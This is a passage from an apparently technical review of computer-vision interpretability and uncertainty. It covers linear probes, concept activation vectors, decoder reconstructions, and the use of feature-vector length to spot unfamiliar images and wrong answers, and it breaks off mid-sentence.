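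Methods that appear to need no group labels often balance the groups indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out image a weight proportional to exp(−γp) within its class, where p is the probability the original network assigns to the correct class and γ is a chosen constant. With γ = 4, a duck in a forest with p = 0.1 counts thirty times as much as a duck on a lake with p = 0.95. This works if the background causes most of the errors, but if blurred or mislabelled photographs cause them, the method gives extra weight to those instead.

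Average pooling also limits what a new final layer can do. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that single features often mix information about the bird and the background, so a new final layer has to keep both or lose both. Suppose a unit responds to both ducks' bills and waves. Its pooled activation can be the same for a duck in a forest and an empty lake, even though its feature map is active in different locations. An ordinary final layer could subtract the waves only if some other unit responds to waves without the bill. The paper's method replaces average pooling with a learned weighting of locations, trained together with the final layer, which can give more weight to the bird's locations before combining them with the background.

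Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit on ImageNet. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new final layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, so much of the preference for texture lies in the features.

### Linear probes

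The new final layer is a linear probe for the type of bird. Alain defines a probe at any layer as

class probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations at that layer, and W and b are the probe's own weights and biases. In ResNet-50, probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes were wrong on 94% of images after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last.

A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can read a property. Its error falls because later layers make the classes easier to read, not because they add information about the image. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it can only keep or lose that information. Alain compares a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as a string of codes. The printout contains everything needed to recognise the lion, but nobody could do so quickly enough to escape.

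Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that probes can succeed on properties that a network's task doesn't require. They trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on its activations still distinguished past from present tense 82.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

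Much of this information came from pretraining, as it did for the birds. Both networks had started with word vectors learned from other text. When the vectors were random instead, both probes scored about 61%. Even without pretraining, a network still encoded some irrelevant information. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, the researchers randomly inserted an extra letter elsewhere. A probe detected that letter well above chance, though less well when the network had fewer units.

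### Random labels and untrained networks

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself and owe little to how the network represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes label words in a language model as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible labels. For the control, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe again. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word goes with which. They define

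selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have reached its accuracy on the real labels largely by memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

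*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that random labels isolate the probe's own ability to learn only if the representation has no information about those labels. If a representation identifies each word, even a simple probe can easily learn any labelling of words.

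The same applies to Waterbirds, whose labels depend on the species. A control could randomly divide the 200 species in the original bird collection into two types. If a linear probe learned that division as well as the real one, the features would identify species, and "waterbird" would be one of many groupings that a final layer could read from them. The new layer in deep feature reweighting would work just as well even then, but we could not conclude that the network had learned what waterbirds have in common.

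Another control is to probe a network that never learned the task. Alain tried this on a small network for handwritten digits before any training. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 8% of the time, but a probe on the network's layers, whose weights were still random, was wrong only 2% of the time. Without this control, 98% accuracy could be mistaken for evidence of learning.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a similar baseline for pictures made of two halves. The top half shows a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to classify, which determines the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied on the top half and scored 0% on pictures where they disagreed. With a 7 or a 9 in the bottom half, a new final layer still classified the bottom half correctly 99% of the time. The baseline, which used features from a network trained only on the 0s and 1s,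 reached 92%, so training on the full pictures added only seven points. With a coat or a dress in the bottom half, training on the full pictures gave no clear advantage over the baseline of 92.1%.

### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls shows whether the original final layer uses the property. To test that, one can remove the probe's direction from the feature vector and see whether the answer changes. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered vector is

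z′ = z − (z · v) v

and the class's logit changes by −(z · v)(w · v), where w is the class's weight vector.

The result of removing a direction depends on which probe supplied it. In the toy cat-and-dog network, a probe could separate indoor cats, (3, 1, 0), from outdoor cats, (4, 2, 0), by the sum of the first two activations or by the first alone. Removing the sum's direction from the indoor vector leaves (1, −1, 0), and the cat probability is still 83%, which suggests that the network does not use the setting. Removing the first unit's direction is the same as ablating that unit, and it changes the answer to "dog", which suggests that the network does use the setting.

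The second conclusion is wrong, because moving a cat outdoors has no effect on the answer. The first unit carries most of the evidence for a cat, so removing it erases that evidence along with the information about the setting. A better intervention adds the difference between the average outdoor and indoor vectors, here (1, 1, 0), which is the change that occurs when a cat moves outdoors. For Waterbirds, the equivalent is to paste the same birds onto both backgrounds and subtract one background's average feature vector from the other's.

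Ravichander and colleagues draw a similar distinction about suppressing a property during training. If the network still does its task well, it doesn't need the property, but a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that it does, because the suppression may have damaged something else.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned probes into a test of what a class depends on, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To ask whether "zebra" depends on stripes, a user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear probe learns to separate their activations at some layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the stripes. For each zebra photograph x, the method computes

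S(x) = (gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activations) · v

This is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Even a random collection of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many sets of random pictures, typically 500, and keep the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

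At the penultimate layer this calculation collapses. The logit is w · z + b, so its gradient is w for every image, and

S(x) = w · v

Either every zebra photograph has a positive S or none does, so the score can only be 1 or 0. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any layer followed only by linear steps. A product of 0.001 and a product of 10 both give a score of 1. An average score of 0.9 over many runs means that 90% of the concept vectors pointed towards the class, not that 90% of the photographs had a positive S.

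The score can also be high for a property that doesn't affect the answer. In the toy network, the vector for "outdoors" points along (1, 1, 0), and its dot product with each class's weights is positive. Both "cat" and "dog" therefore get the maximum score for a property that changes neither probability. Adding (−1, −1, 0) to both sets of weights would change both scores to 0 without changing any probability.

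Using the probability of class k in place of its logit removes this problem. The sensitivity becomes

p_k × (w_k − Σ_j p_j w_j) · v

where j runs over all classes and p is the softmax probability. In the toy network it is zero, as it should be. With only two classes its sign is still the same for every image, so the score still cannot lie between 0 and 1. With more classes the sign can vary, because different images have different rivals.

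Aslam and colleagues see the collapse as an advantage, because one product replaces a separate calculation for every image. They propose using the penultimate layer as a shortcut for the few layers before it. In their tests, the average difference between the scores mostly stayed below 0.25 up to four layers back. Layers further apart can give contradictory scores. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found this for the concept "cross" in one network, even though probes could read shapes in each of the layers with over 93% accuracy.

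The all-or-nothing rule also makes scores unstable. If w · v is close to zero, a slightly different set of random pictures can change the score from 0 to 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) criticises the rule as overconfident, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that scores can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept pictures. For Waterbirds, a more informative number would be the average change in waterbird's lead when the same birds move from land to water. Because the layer is linear, this is exactly the difference between the two classes' weights multiplied by the average change in the feature vector.

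In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked TCAV against known answers. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one feature of skin lesions, such as irregular pigmentation, and balanced the other features in the training images. Their own version of TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of the 16. The version in Captum, a widely used software library, failed on all three classifiers they tried it on, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Earlier layers can also produce such scores if the concept happens to affect the classifier's output in the same direction for every image in a class.

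One method generated lesion images in which a single feature gradually changed, and recorded how the classifier responded. It was right for all 16 classifiers. That comparison favours the image generator, because the same model labelled the images for both the generator and the classifiers. But the method was also right for all 12 classifiers whose labels came from a second model.

### Rebuilding the image from its activations

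A probe can show only whether activations encode a property that someone chose to test for. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) instead try to recover the whole image, in effect probing for every pixel. Their method, ClaDec, freezes a trained classifier and trains a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the original image from one layer's activations.

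Decoders can introduce faults, such as blurring, that a viewer could mistake for a loss of information in the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos therefore also take an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture and train both halves only to reproduce the picture. They attribute to the classifier only the differences between the two reconstructions. The table gives the results for a small network that recognises ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The error is the squared difference from the original pixels.

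| Activations given to the decoder | Error with the classifier | Error with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier layer | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| Last convolutional layer | 4.56 | 3.63 |
| Ten logits | 28.6 | 8.48 |

At the last convolutional layer, an encoder trained only for reconstruction has an error of 3.63, about 80% of the classifier's 4.56, so most of what looks wrong in those pictures is not evidence about the classifier. At the logits, the autoencoder's error is only about 30% of the classifier's, so the classifier has discarded much more. What it kept was useful for the task, since a new classifier trained on pictures rebuilt from the logits was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the autoencoder's more accurate pictures.

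The network misclassified one sandal whose reconstruction from the last convolutional layer looked like a sneaker, with no openings, while the autoencoder's reconstruction still looked like a sandal. This comparison suggests that the error arose before the final layer, unlike the errors on Waterbirds. If so, a new final layer might not correct it. But the decoder is trained to reduce total pixel error, so it may leave out the openings even if a probe could still find a faint trace of them in the layer.

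The decoder can also add details that the original image lacks. When the activations don't determine a pixel's value, the guess with the smallest squared error is that pixel's average over all training images with the same activations. If half of those images show a handle, the result is a grey smear. If nearly all of them show one, the decoder draws a clear handle, even on a bag that has none. Schneider and Vlachos interpret the uniform handbags in their reconstructions as prototypes that the network learned, but this averaging could produce them too.

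On Waterbirds, the same effect could be seriously misleading. Suppose a feature vector encoded that the bird was a duck but nothing about the background. A decoder trained on the original images would still show mostly water behind the duck, because 95% of the waterbirds in those images were on water. Training the decoder on images with balanced backgrounds would expose the mistake, because a duck would no longer predict water. Comparing the picture with an autoencoder's would not help, since the autoencoder can store the real background.

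## Shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar objects

Every bird in Waterbirds belongs to one of the classifier's two classes. In ordinary use, a classifier also receives pictures of things that belong to none of its classes, but it still has to choose a class. Researchers call spotting such pictures open-set recognition, and one of the simplest clues is the length of the feature vector.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and measured the average length of its feature vectors for test images from all ten. At the start of training, known and unseen classes had vectors of similar length. As training went on, the vectors for the six known classes grew much more than those for the four unseen ones.

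Vaze and colleagues trace the difference to the training loss. For an image of class c, it is

loss = −w_c · z + log Σ_j exp(w_j · z)

where w_j is the weight vector of class j. This is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. In the toy cat-and-dog network, doubling z = (3, 1, 0) lowers the loss from 0.18 to 0.04 if the photograph shows a cat, but raises it from 1.78 to 3.24 if it shows a dog. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of easy images and holds back those of images that the network tends to get wrong. Vaze and colleagues suggest that images of new classes resemble the hard ones.

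The gap doesn't depend on vectors growing, though. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, feature vectors can get shorter overall during training while known and unfamiliar images still separate. The gap does seem to depend on the network having learned to classify. When Vaze and colleagues made the penalty so strong that accuracy on the six classes fell to 30%, the network's scores separated known from new classes no better than guessing.

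### The largest logit as a score

Vaze and colleagues recommend flagging an image as new if its largest logit is low. The largest logit depends on both the length and the direction of the feature vector, whereas softmax confidence loses much of the information about length.

| Photograph | Logits | Largest logit | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog that could be either breed | 4, 4, −8 | 4 | 50% |
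| A teapot | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 69% |

Softmax confidence is higher for the teapot, because the dog has two strong candidates. The largest logit ranks them the other way round.

The choice of score often matters less than the quality of the classifier. One test used 20 known and 180 new classes from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. It measured AUROC, the chance that a random image from a known class scores higher than a random image from a new one. On the same network, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.696 and softmax confidence had 0.689. Longer training, more varied training images and other standard improvements raised the network's accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of the largest logit to 0.830. Across the small benchmarks researchers commonly use, accuracy on known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

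### Familiar features that are missing

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that these scores work mainly by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, a teapot gets a low score because it has no fur, whiskers or wheels, not because any unit responds to spouts.

The first test was a count of strong activations in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes had an average of about 10 activations above a threshold of 1, and images from the other four classes had about 6. Images from the new classes had fewer activations above every threshold except the very lowest. This fits the hypothesis, but the same counts would result if every unit responded a little more weakly to new objects.

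A second experiment looked at which units were responsible. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and kept seven others, including cats, cars and sofas, as new classes. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, and from matching classes in ImageNet. To find the units that respond to the object itself, they blurred everything inside the outline, left the background sharp, and compared the activations:

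on-object score of unit j for class k = average of (activation on the original − activation on the blurred copy)

where the average runs over images of class k. A score above 0.02 makes the unit a presence feature for that class, because its activation falls when the object disappears. A score below −0.02 makes it an absence feature. The blur keeps the object's outline, so the test can miss units that respond only to shape.

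Either kind of unit can have a positive or negative weight for the class, which gives four types. For each photograph of a new object, the researchers took the class with the largest logit and computed how far each unit's contribution fell below its average for known images of that class. The table shows the totals for image 838, which had the lowest top logit of the 857 photographs of new objects.

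| Type of unit | When the object is blurred, its activation | Weight for the class | Amount by which it lowered the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.05 |

Missing positive features account for 83% of the total shortfall. Image 838 was certain to have a large shortfall because it had the lowest top logit, so the informative result is the source of the shortfall, not its size. Across the other photographs, positive presence features also explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the new objects that looked most familiar, these features contributed more than they did in the average known image.

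The signs of the final weights can be arbitrary, since adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the signs without changing any prediction. Dietterich and Guyer started their weights near zero and trained them with weight decay, then checked that each unit's weights summed to almost zero across the classes. A positive weight therefore means the unit favours that class over the average class.

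The four types in the tally leave out units that the blur hardly affected, a gap the paper doesn't discuss. A unit that responded only to unfamiliar objects would be missing from the table, because it would be inactive on known objects with or without the blur. The count on CIFAR-10 is some evidence that few such units exist, since new classes produced fewer strong activations there.

### Three predictions from the hypothesis

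Dietterich and Guyer also tested what else should be true if the hypothesis is right. They first predicted that the largest logit would do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average:

distance² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ describes how the features vary together within classes. The distance treats any unusual activation as a sign of novelty, whether or not the unit matters to the class. Over five sets of known and new classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for the largest logit and from 0.45 to 0.63 for the distance.

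The Mahalanobis distance does much better on images that differ from the training data in more than just class. When Park and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on close-up photographs of textures, the distance scored 0.955 and the largest logit scored 0.884. So feature vectors can contain evidence of unfamiliarity that the logits lack, at least for images that look nothing like the training photographs.

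The next prediction was that hiding a familiar object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer filled the outlines of known objects with blur, the AUROC for telling new objects from known ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. A dog behind a fence could therefore be mistaken for a new object. Conversely, an unknown object should be missed when a known one appears beside it in a photograph, because the known one supplies all the expected features.

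Finally, they predicted that training on extra classes would help by producing more informative features. With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The Mahalanobis distance improved less, from 0.540 to 0.588. Units also became more specialised. Counting the top 40% of activations as active, every unit was active on at least 20% of the known-class test images after ordinary training. After training with the extra classes, a few units were active on 2% or less. Images of new classes still produced fewer strong activations than images of known classes.

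### Length as the top score of a hidden classifier

The familiarity hypothesis concerns logits, which depend on the class weights. Length alone does not, and it still separates known from unfamiliar images. Park and colleagues explain this by showing that the L1 length, the sum of the activations, is close to the top logit of a second classifier hidden in the same layer. To construct it, replace every positive final weight with 1 and every other weight with −1. The hidden logit of class k is then

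h_k = Σ_j b_kj × a_j

where a_j is the activation of unit j and b_kj is 1 or −1.

For a = (3, 1, 0), the signs (1, 1, −1) give 3 + 1 − 0 = 4, which is the full L1 length. The signs (1, −1, −1) give 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. No pattern of signs can give more than 4, because the activations are never negative, and a class reaches 4 only if all the active units have a sign of 1. The theorem states how far a hidden logit can fall short:

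0 ≤ (L1 length) − h_k ≤ (largest activation) × Σ_j |s_j − b_kj|

where s_j is 1 if unit j is active and −1 if it is not. In the example, s = (1, 1, −1). The second pattern differs from it in one place, by 2, so the bound is 3 × 2 = 6, and the actual shortfall is 2. If training makes the signs of a class's weights match the units that its images activate, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the length equals the hidden logit of the correct class.

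Park and colleagues measured this in a five-layer network and in ResNet-18. As training progressed, the hidden classifier became more accurate, and its top logit moved closer to the feature vector's length. They reason that a classifier tends to be less confident about unfamiliar images, so the length should also be smaller for these images.

The argument depends mostly on that last step, which relies on earlier theory about classifier confidence that holds only under certain conditions. We can conclude very little from the equality alone. In the toy network, the cat weights (1, 0.2, −0.5) have the signs (1, 1, −1), and the dog weights (0.2, 1, 0.5) have the signs (1, 1, 1). For the vector (3, 1, 0), the length equals the top hidden logit, as the theorem allows, but cat and dog both have a hidden logit of 4, so the hidden classifier cannot tell which one the image shows.

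### What labels the network needs

A feature vector's length can be measured without reference to any class, so Park and colleagues asked whether it would still distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones if the classes were meaningless. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of label and compared the feature lengths for CIFAR-10 with those for six other datasets, including street numbers, textures and scenes.

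| Label given to each training image | Are unfamiliar images shorter than training images? | Does this carry over to test images? |
|---|---|---|
| Its true class | Yes | Yes |
| A class of its own, shared with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A class of its own, with no copies | Yes | No |
| 0 or 1 at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | There is nothing to carry over |

A network trained on random labels can only memorise which image has which label. Its feature vectors were longer for the memorised images than for unfamiliar ones, but the difference did not extend to CIFAR-10 images outside the training set. In this case, length indicates whether an image was in the training data, not whether it shows a familiar kind of object. The difference can extend to new images of familiar objects only if images that share a label have something in common.

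Length fails in the last row for another reason. A network that gives every image the same answer does not have to tell images apart, and almost the same units were active for all of them. Across the other four networks, length worked better the closer each unit came to being active for half the images.

### The negative-aware norm

Training teaches a network which units to switch off for a class as well as which to switch on, but a unit at zero adds nothing to the length. Park and colleagues therefore divide the length by the number of active units:

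negative-aware norm = (sum of the activations) / (number of activations above zero)

The negative-aware norm is the average activation of the units that are on. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both have an L1 length of 4, but their negative-aware norms are 2 and 1.33. The first vector's norm is higher because the same total is divided by fewer active units.

How much the correction helps depends on the layer. The table gives the AUROC for ImageNet networks, averaged over photographs of plants, textures and two collections of scenes. A projection head is a small extra network that some training methods place after the pooled features.

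| Layer of ResNet-50 | L1 length | Negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of a projection head | 0.580 | 0.923 |
| Average-pooled features | 0.871 | 0.863 |

The large improvement occurs only in the projection head. In the ordinary penultimate layer, plain length does slightly better. Park and colleagues suggest that average pooling makes it hard for the network to switch units off. A faint response in one corner of the image is enough for a unit to count as active.

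The length of the feature vector can't be used directly with every model either. The vision transformer the researchers tested ends with a normalisation step that can remove the information about length, so they had to add a small network after it and train that first.

### How the signal fades from layer to layer

An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a new class or because it has been altered. Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied gradual alterations, such as rotating handwritten digits or adding noise to photographs (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). As the rotation or noise increased, the signals in the later layers weakened, and this loss of signal grew with each successive layer.

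Kang and colleagues attribute the shorter vectors to trained weights that respond mainly to the few directions in which training images vary. For example, if a layer responds only to the direction (1, 0), a training image with activations (1, 0) passes through at full strength. An altered image with activations (0.6, 0.8) has the same length but passes through at only 0.6 of its strength. If an altered image lost a fifth of its strength in each of five layers, about a third would remain. In networks for digits and for CIFAR-10, the researchers confirmed that more of the signal fell outside the main directions of the next layer's weights as the images moved further from the training data.

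They also prove a version of this for simplified networks with two classes and no biases. With enough depth and width, training drives each layer towards responding to a single direction, and the output stays large only if the signal entering each layer has a sizeable component along that layer's direction. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs many directions, so the theorem describes a tendency but doesn't predict how much a real network's features will shrink.

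When little of the image's signal is left, the biases determine the output. Across eight datasets, predictions drifted towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the image. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, notably adversarial images.

A developer can make use of this drift by choosing what the network falls back on. In one experiment, a network could name one of ten classes or decline to answer. It earned 1 point for a correct class, lost 4 for a wrong one, and got 0 for declining. Without seeing the image, any class has an expected score of

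0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so the best blind choice is to decline. A network trained to predict these scores declined more and more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never did, because declining is never the right label in its training data and so plays no part in the answer it drifts towards.

### Comparisons on ImageNet

Much of the evidence so far comes from small images and few classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared many scores on larger datasets and tested new classes separately from known classes with a changed appearance. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50. Energy is log Σ exp(logit), a smoothed version of the largest logit.

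| What is unfamiliar | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, unlike the known ones | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New ImageNet classes, similar to the known ones | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| New bird species, unlike the known ones | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| New bird species, similar to the known ones | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Known classes in paintings and other artworks | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
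| Known classes with blur, noise or other damage | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores sensitive to feature length are the most dependable. This is true on average, but nearly all of the advantage comes from the last two rows of the table. On the easier new ImageNet classes, the largest logit scored 0.8028 and softmax confidence scored 0.8016, so length added almost nothing to softmax confidence for recognising new kinds of object.

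The result may depend on the network. With a ResNet-34 and similar sets of new ImageNet classes, Dietterich and Guyer found a clearer advantage for the largest logit, though the advantage was still smaller for the harder classes (0.732 against 0.718) than for the easier ones (0.818 against 0.785).

Training methods can also make the length of the feature vector a weaker signal that an object is unfamiliar. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that mixup lowered the largest logit's average AUROC for detecting images from other datasets, from 0.944 to 0.866. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell less, from 0.934 to 0.878, making it the better detector of the two.

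The length-sensitive scores held up better than Outlier Exposure, a more elaborate method that trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of sample outliers. Outlier Exposure was nearly perfect with CIFAR-10, reaching 0.986 on images from other datasets, but its best average in the large-scale tests was 0.758, compared with 0.793 for a normally trained network scored by its largest logit. Wang and colleagues found that the method works when the sample outliers resemble the ones in the test, but such samples are hard to collect for a network that already covers 1,000 classes.

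### New classes that look familiar

If these scores measure familiarity, they should fail on a new class that shares features with a known one. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how similar the new classes are to the known ones. They measured similarity by distance in the category tree for ImageNet, and by 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, for birds. The AUROC of the largest logit was lower for similar classes in every dataset, falling from 0.883 to 0.793 for birds and from 0.940 to 0.822 for cars. Similarity mattered far more than the number of new classes. Increasing the number of randomly chosen new ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006.

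Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 745 bird species, and again on 1,501 insect species, then tested it on new species at seven distances from the known ones in the biological family tree. The nearest shared a genus with a known species, and the farthest were plants and fungi. For the nearest species, the AUROC of the largest logit was 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. So in about a third of comparisons between a bird from one of these new species and a bird from a known one, the new bird scored as more familiar. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". Their example is a mushroom identification app, where the dangerous error is to mistake a new poisonous species for a similar edible one.

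Detection generally became easier with distance, but harder at the last step, from other animals to plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants are often in the background of the training photographs. If so, a picture of a bush with no bird in it can be mistaken for something familiar for the same reason that a bird feeder can be classified as a hummingbird.

Other scores had the same problem. With groups of five networks, the AUROC on the nearest bird species was 0.701 for the largest average logit, 0.670 for disagreement between the networks, and 0.641 for distance to the most similar training image. Lang and colleagues also tried to discourage features that related species share by penalising the network when its features revealed an image's genus, family or order. For a single network, this raised the AUROC on the nearest species only from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds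 and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects, and it made more distant species harder to detect.

The toy network shows why a better formula may not be enough. If photographs of a fox and a cat both give the vector (3, 1, 0), every score computed from that vector will be the same for both. To detect the fox, the network would need a unit that responds differently to foxes and cats, and training on cats and dogs alone does little to produce one.

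## Whether feature length signals a wrong answer

A classifier also mislabels objects from its own classes, such as calling a dog a "cat". Zhu and Zu (2021), in *A Softmax-free Loss Function Based on Predefined Optimal-distribution of Latent Features*, tested whether short feature vectors indicate these mistakes. They split each of four datasets at the average feature length (the L2 norm) and measured accuracy above and below it. The last column is an estimate that assumes half the images lie on each side.

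| Dataset | Accuracy, shorter than average | Accuracy, longer than average | Share of all errors that have long vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 96.3% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 82.2% | 39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 54.7% | 70.0% | 40% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 87.5% | 94.6% | 30% |

On all four datasets, the classifier is more often right when the feature vector is long, but many of its answers with long vectors are still wrong, including 30% on Tiny ImageNet. Most of its answers with short vectors are right. On CIFAR-10, rejecting every answer with a short vector would discard about eight correct answers for each error removed.

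Zhu and Zu suggest that short vectors consist of small activations, so any disturbance is large relative to them. In the toy cat-and-dog network, adding 1 to the second activation changes (3, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 0), and the answer is still "cat". The same disturbance changes the shorter vector (0.6, 0.2, 0) to (0.6, 1.2, 0), and the answer becomes "dog". This explanation works only if disturbances are about as large for short vectors as for long ones.

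These networks were trained with the loss (1 − cos θ)² instead of the usual softmax loss. Here θ is the angle between an image's feature vector and a fixed direction for the correct class, so the loss did not depend on the vector's length. Zhu and Zu state that softmax networks follow the same pattern but give no figures. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) offers some support. It reports that length and accuracy were correlated in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but not how strongly.

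*On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* rescaled every feature vector and every class's weight vector to length 1 in nine ImageNet networks. Accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 74.7% for ResNet-50 and from 78.3% to 77.5% for ResNet-152. Apart from the effect of biases, rescaling a feature vector cannot change which class scores highest, so the small loss must come mainly from rescaling the class weights. The experiment confirms that direction determines the answer, but it doesn't test whether answers with long feature vectors are more often right.

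### What length adds to softmax confidence

Softmax confidence already depends partly on length, so measuring length separately is worthwhile only if it adds information about whether the answer is right. The cleanest test would compare images with the same softmax confidence but feature vectors of different lengths, such as (3, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) in the toy network. Length would add information if answers with the longer vector were right more often.

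Feature length may miss many errors, because a picture that strongly resembles two classes can have a long feature vector that points between them.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well several scores separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. The largest logit and energy (a smoothed version of it) keep more information about feature length than softmax confidence does.

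| Network and dataset | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.847 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.905 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.851 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.791 | 0.780 |

Softmax confidence did best in all six cases, and Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For unfamiliar objects, by contrast, the largest logit had usually matched or beaten it. The largest logit is probably worse at detecting wrong answers because it doesn't show how close the second-largest logit is, and the two are close when, for example, a dog could be either of two breeds.

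Even softmax confidence misses many errors. A threshold that accepts 95% of ResNet-110's correct answers also accepts 43% of its errors on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. With the largest logit, those figures are 53% and 71%. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T, can make confidence match accuracy on average, but it does little to change which answers get lower confidence than others, so it barely helps detect errors. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the best T for the test images themselves, ResNet-110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.908 to 0.909.

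These comparisons do not show whether length would help alongside softmax confidence. Zhu and colleagues did not test feature length on its own, and the largest logit combines length with direction. Zhu and Zu's figures allow only a rough estimate. If half the images lie on each side of the average length, a score with two values, "long" and "short", would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on CIFAR-100. The exact lengths would probably do better, but these estimates do not show how often length could be used to detect an error that softmax confidence misses.

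### Different rules for errors and unfamiliar images

Zhu and colleagues explain why a good detector of unfamiliar images can be a poor detector of errors by working out the best possible rule for each task. For errors, suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs c. Answering has an expected cost of 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, so the best rule is to answer if

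max_y P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

where P(y | x) is the true probability of class y for image x. For unfamiliar images, the best rule is to accept an image if

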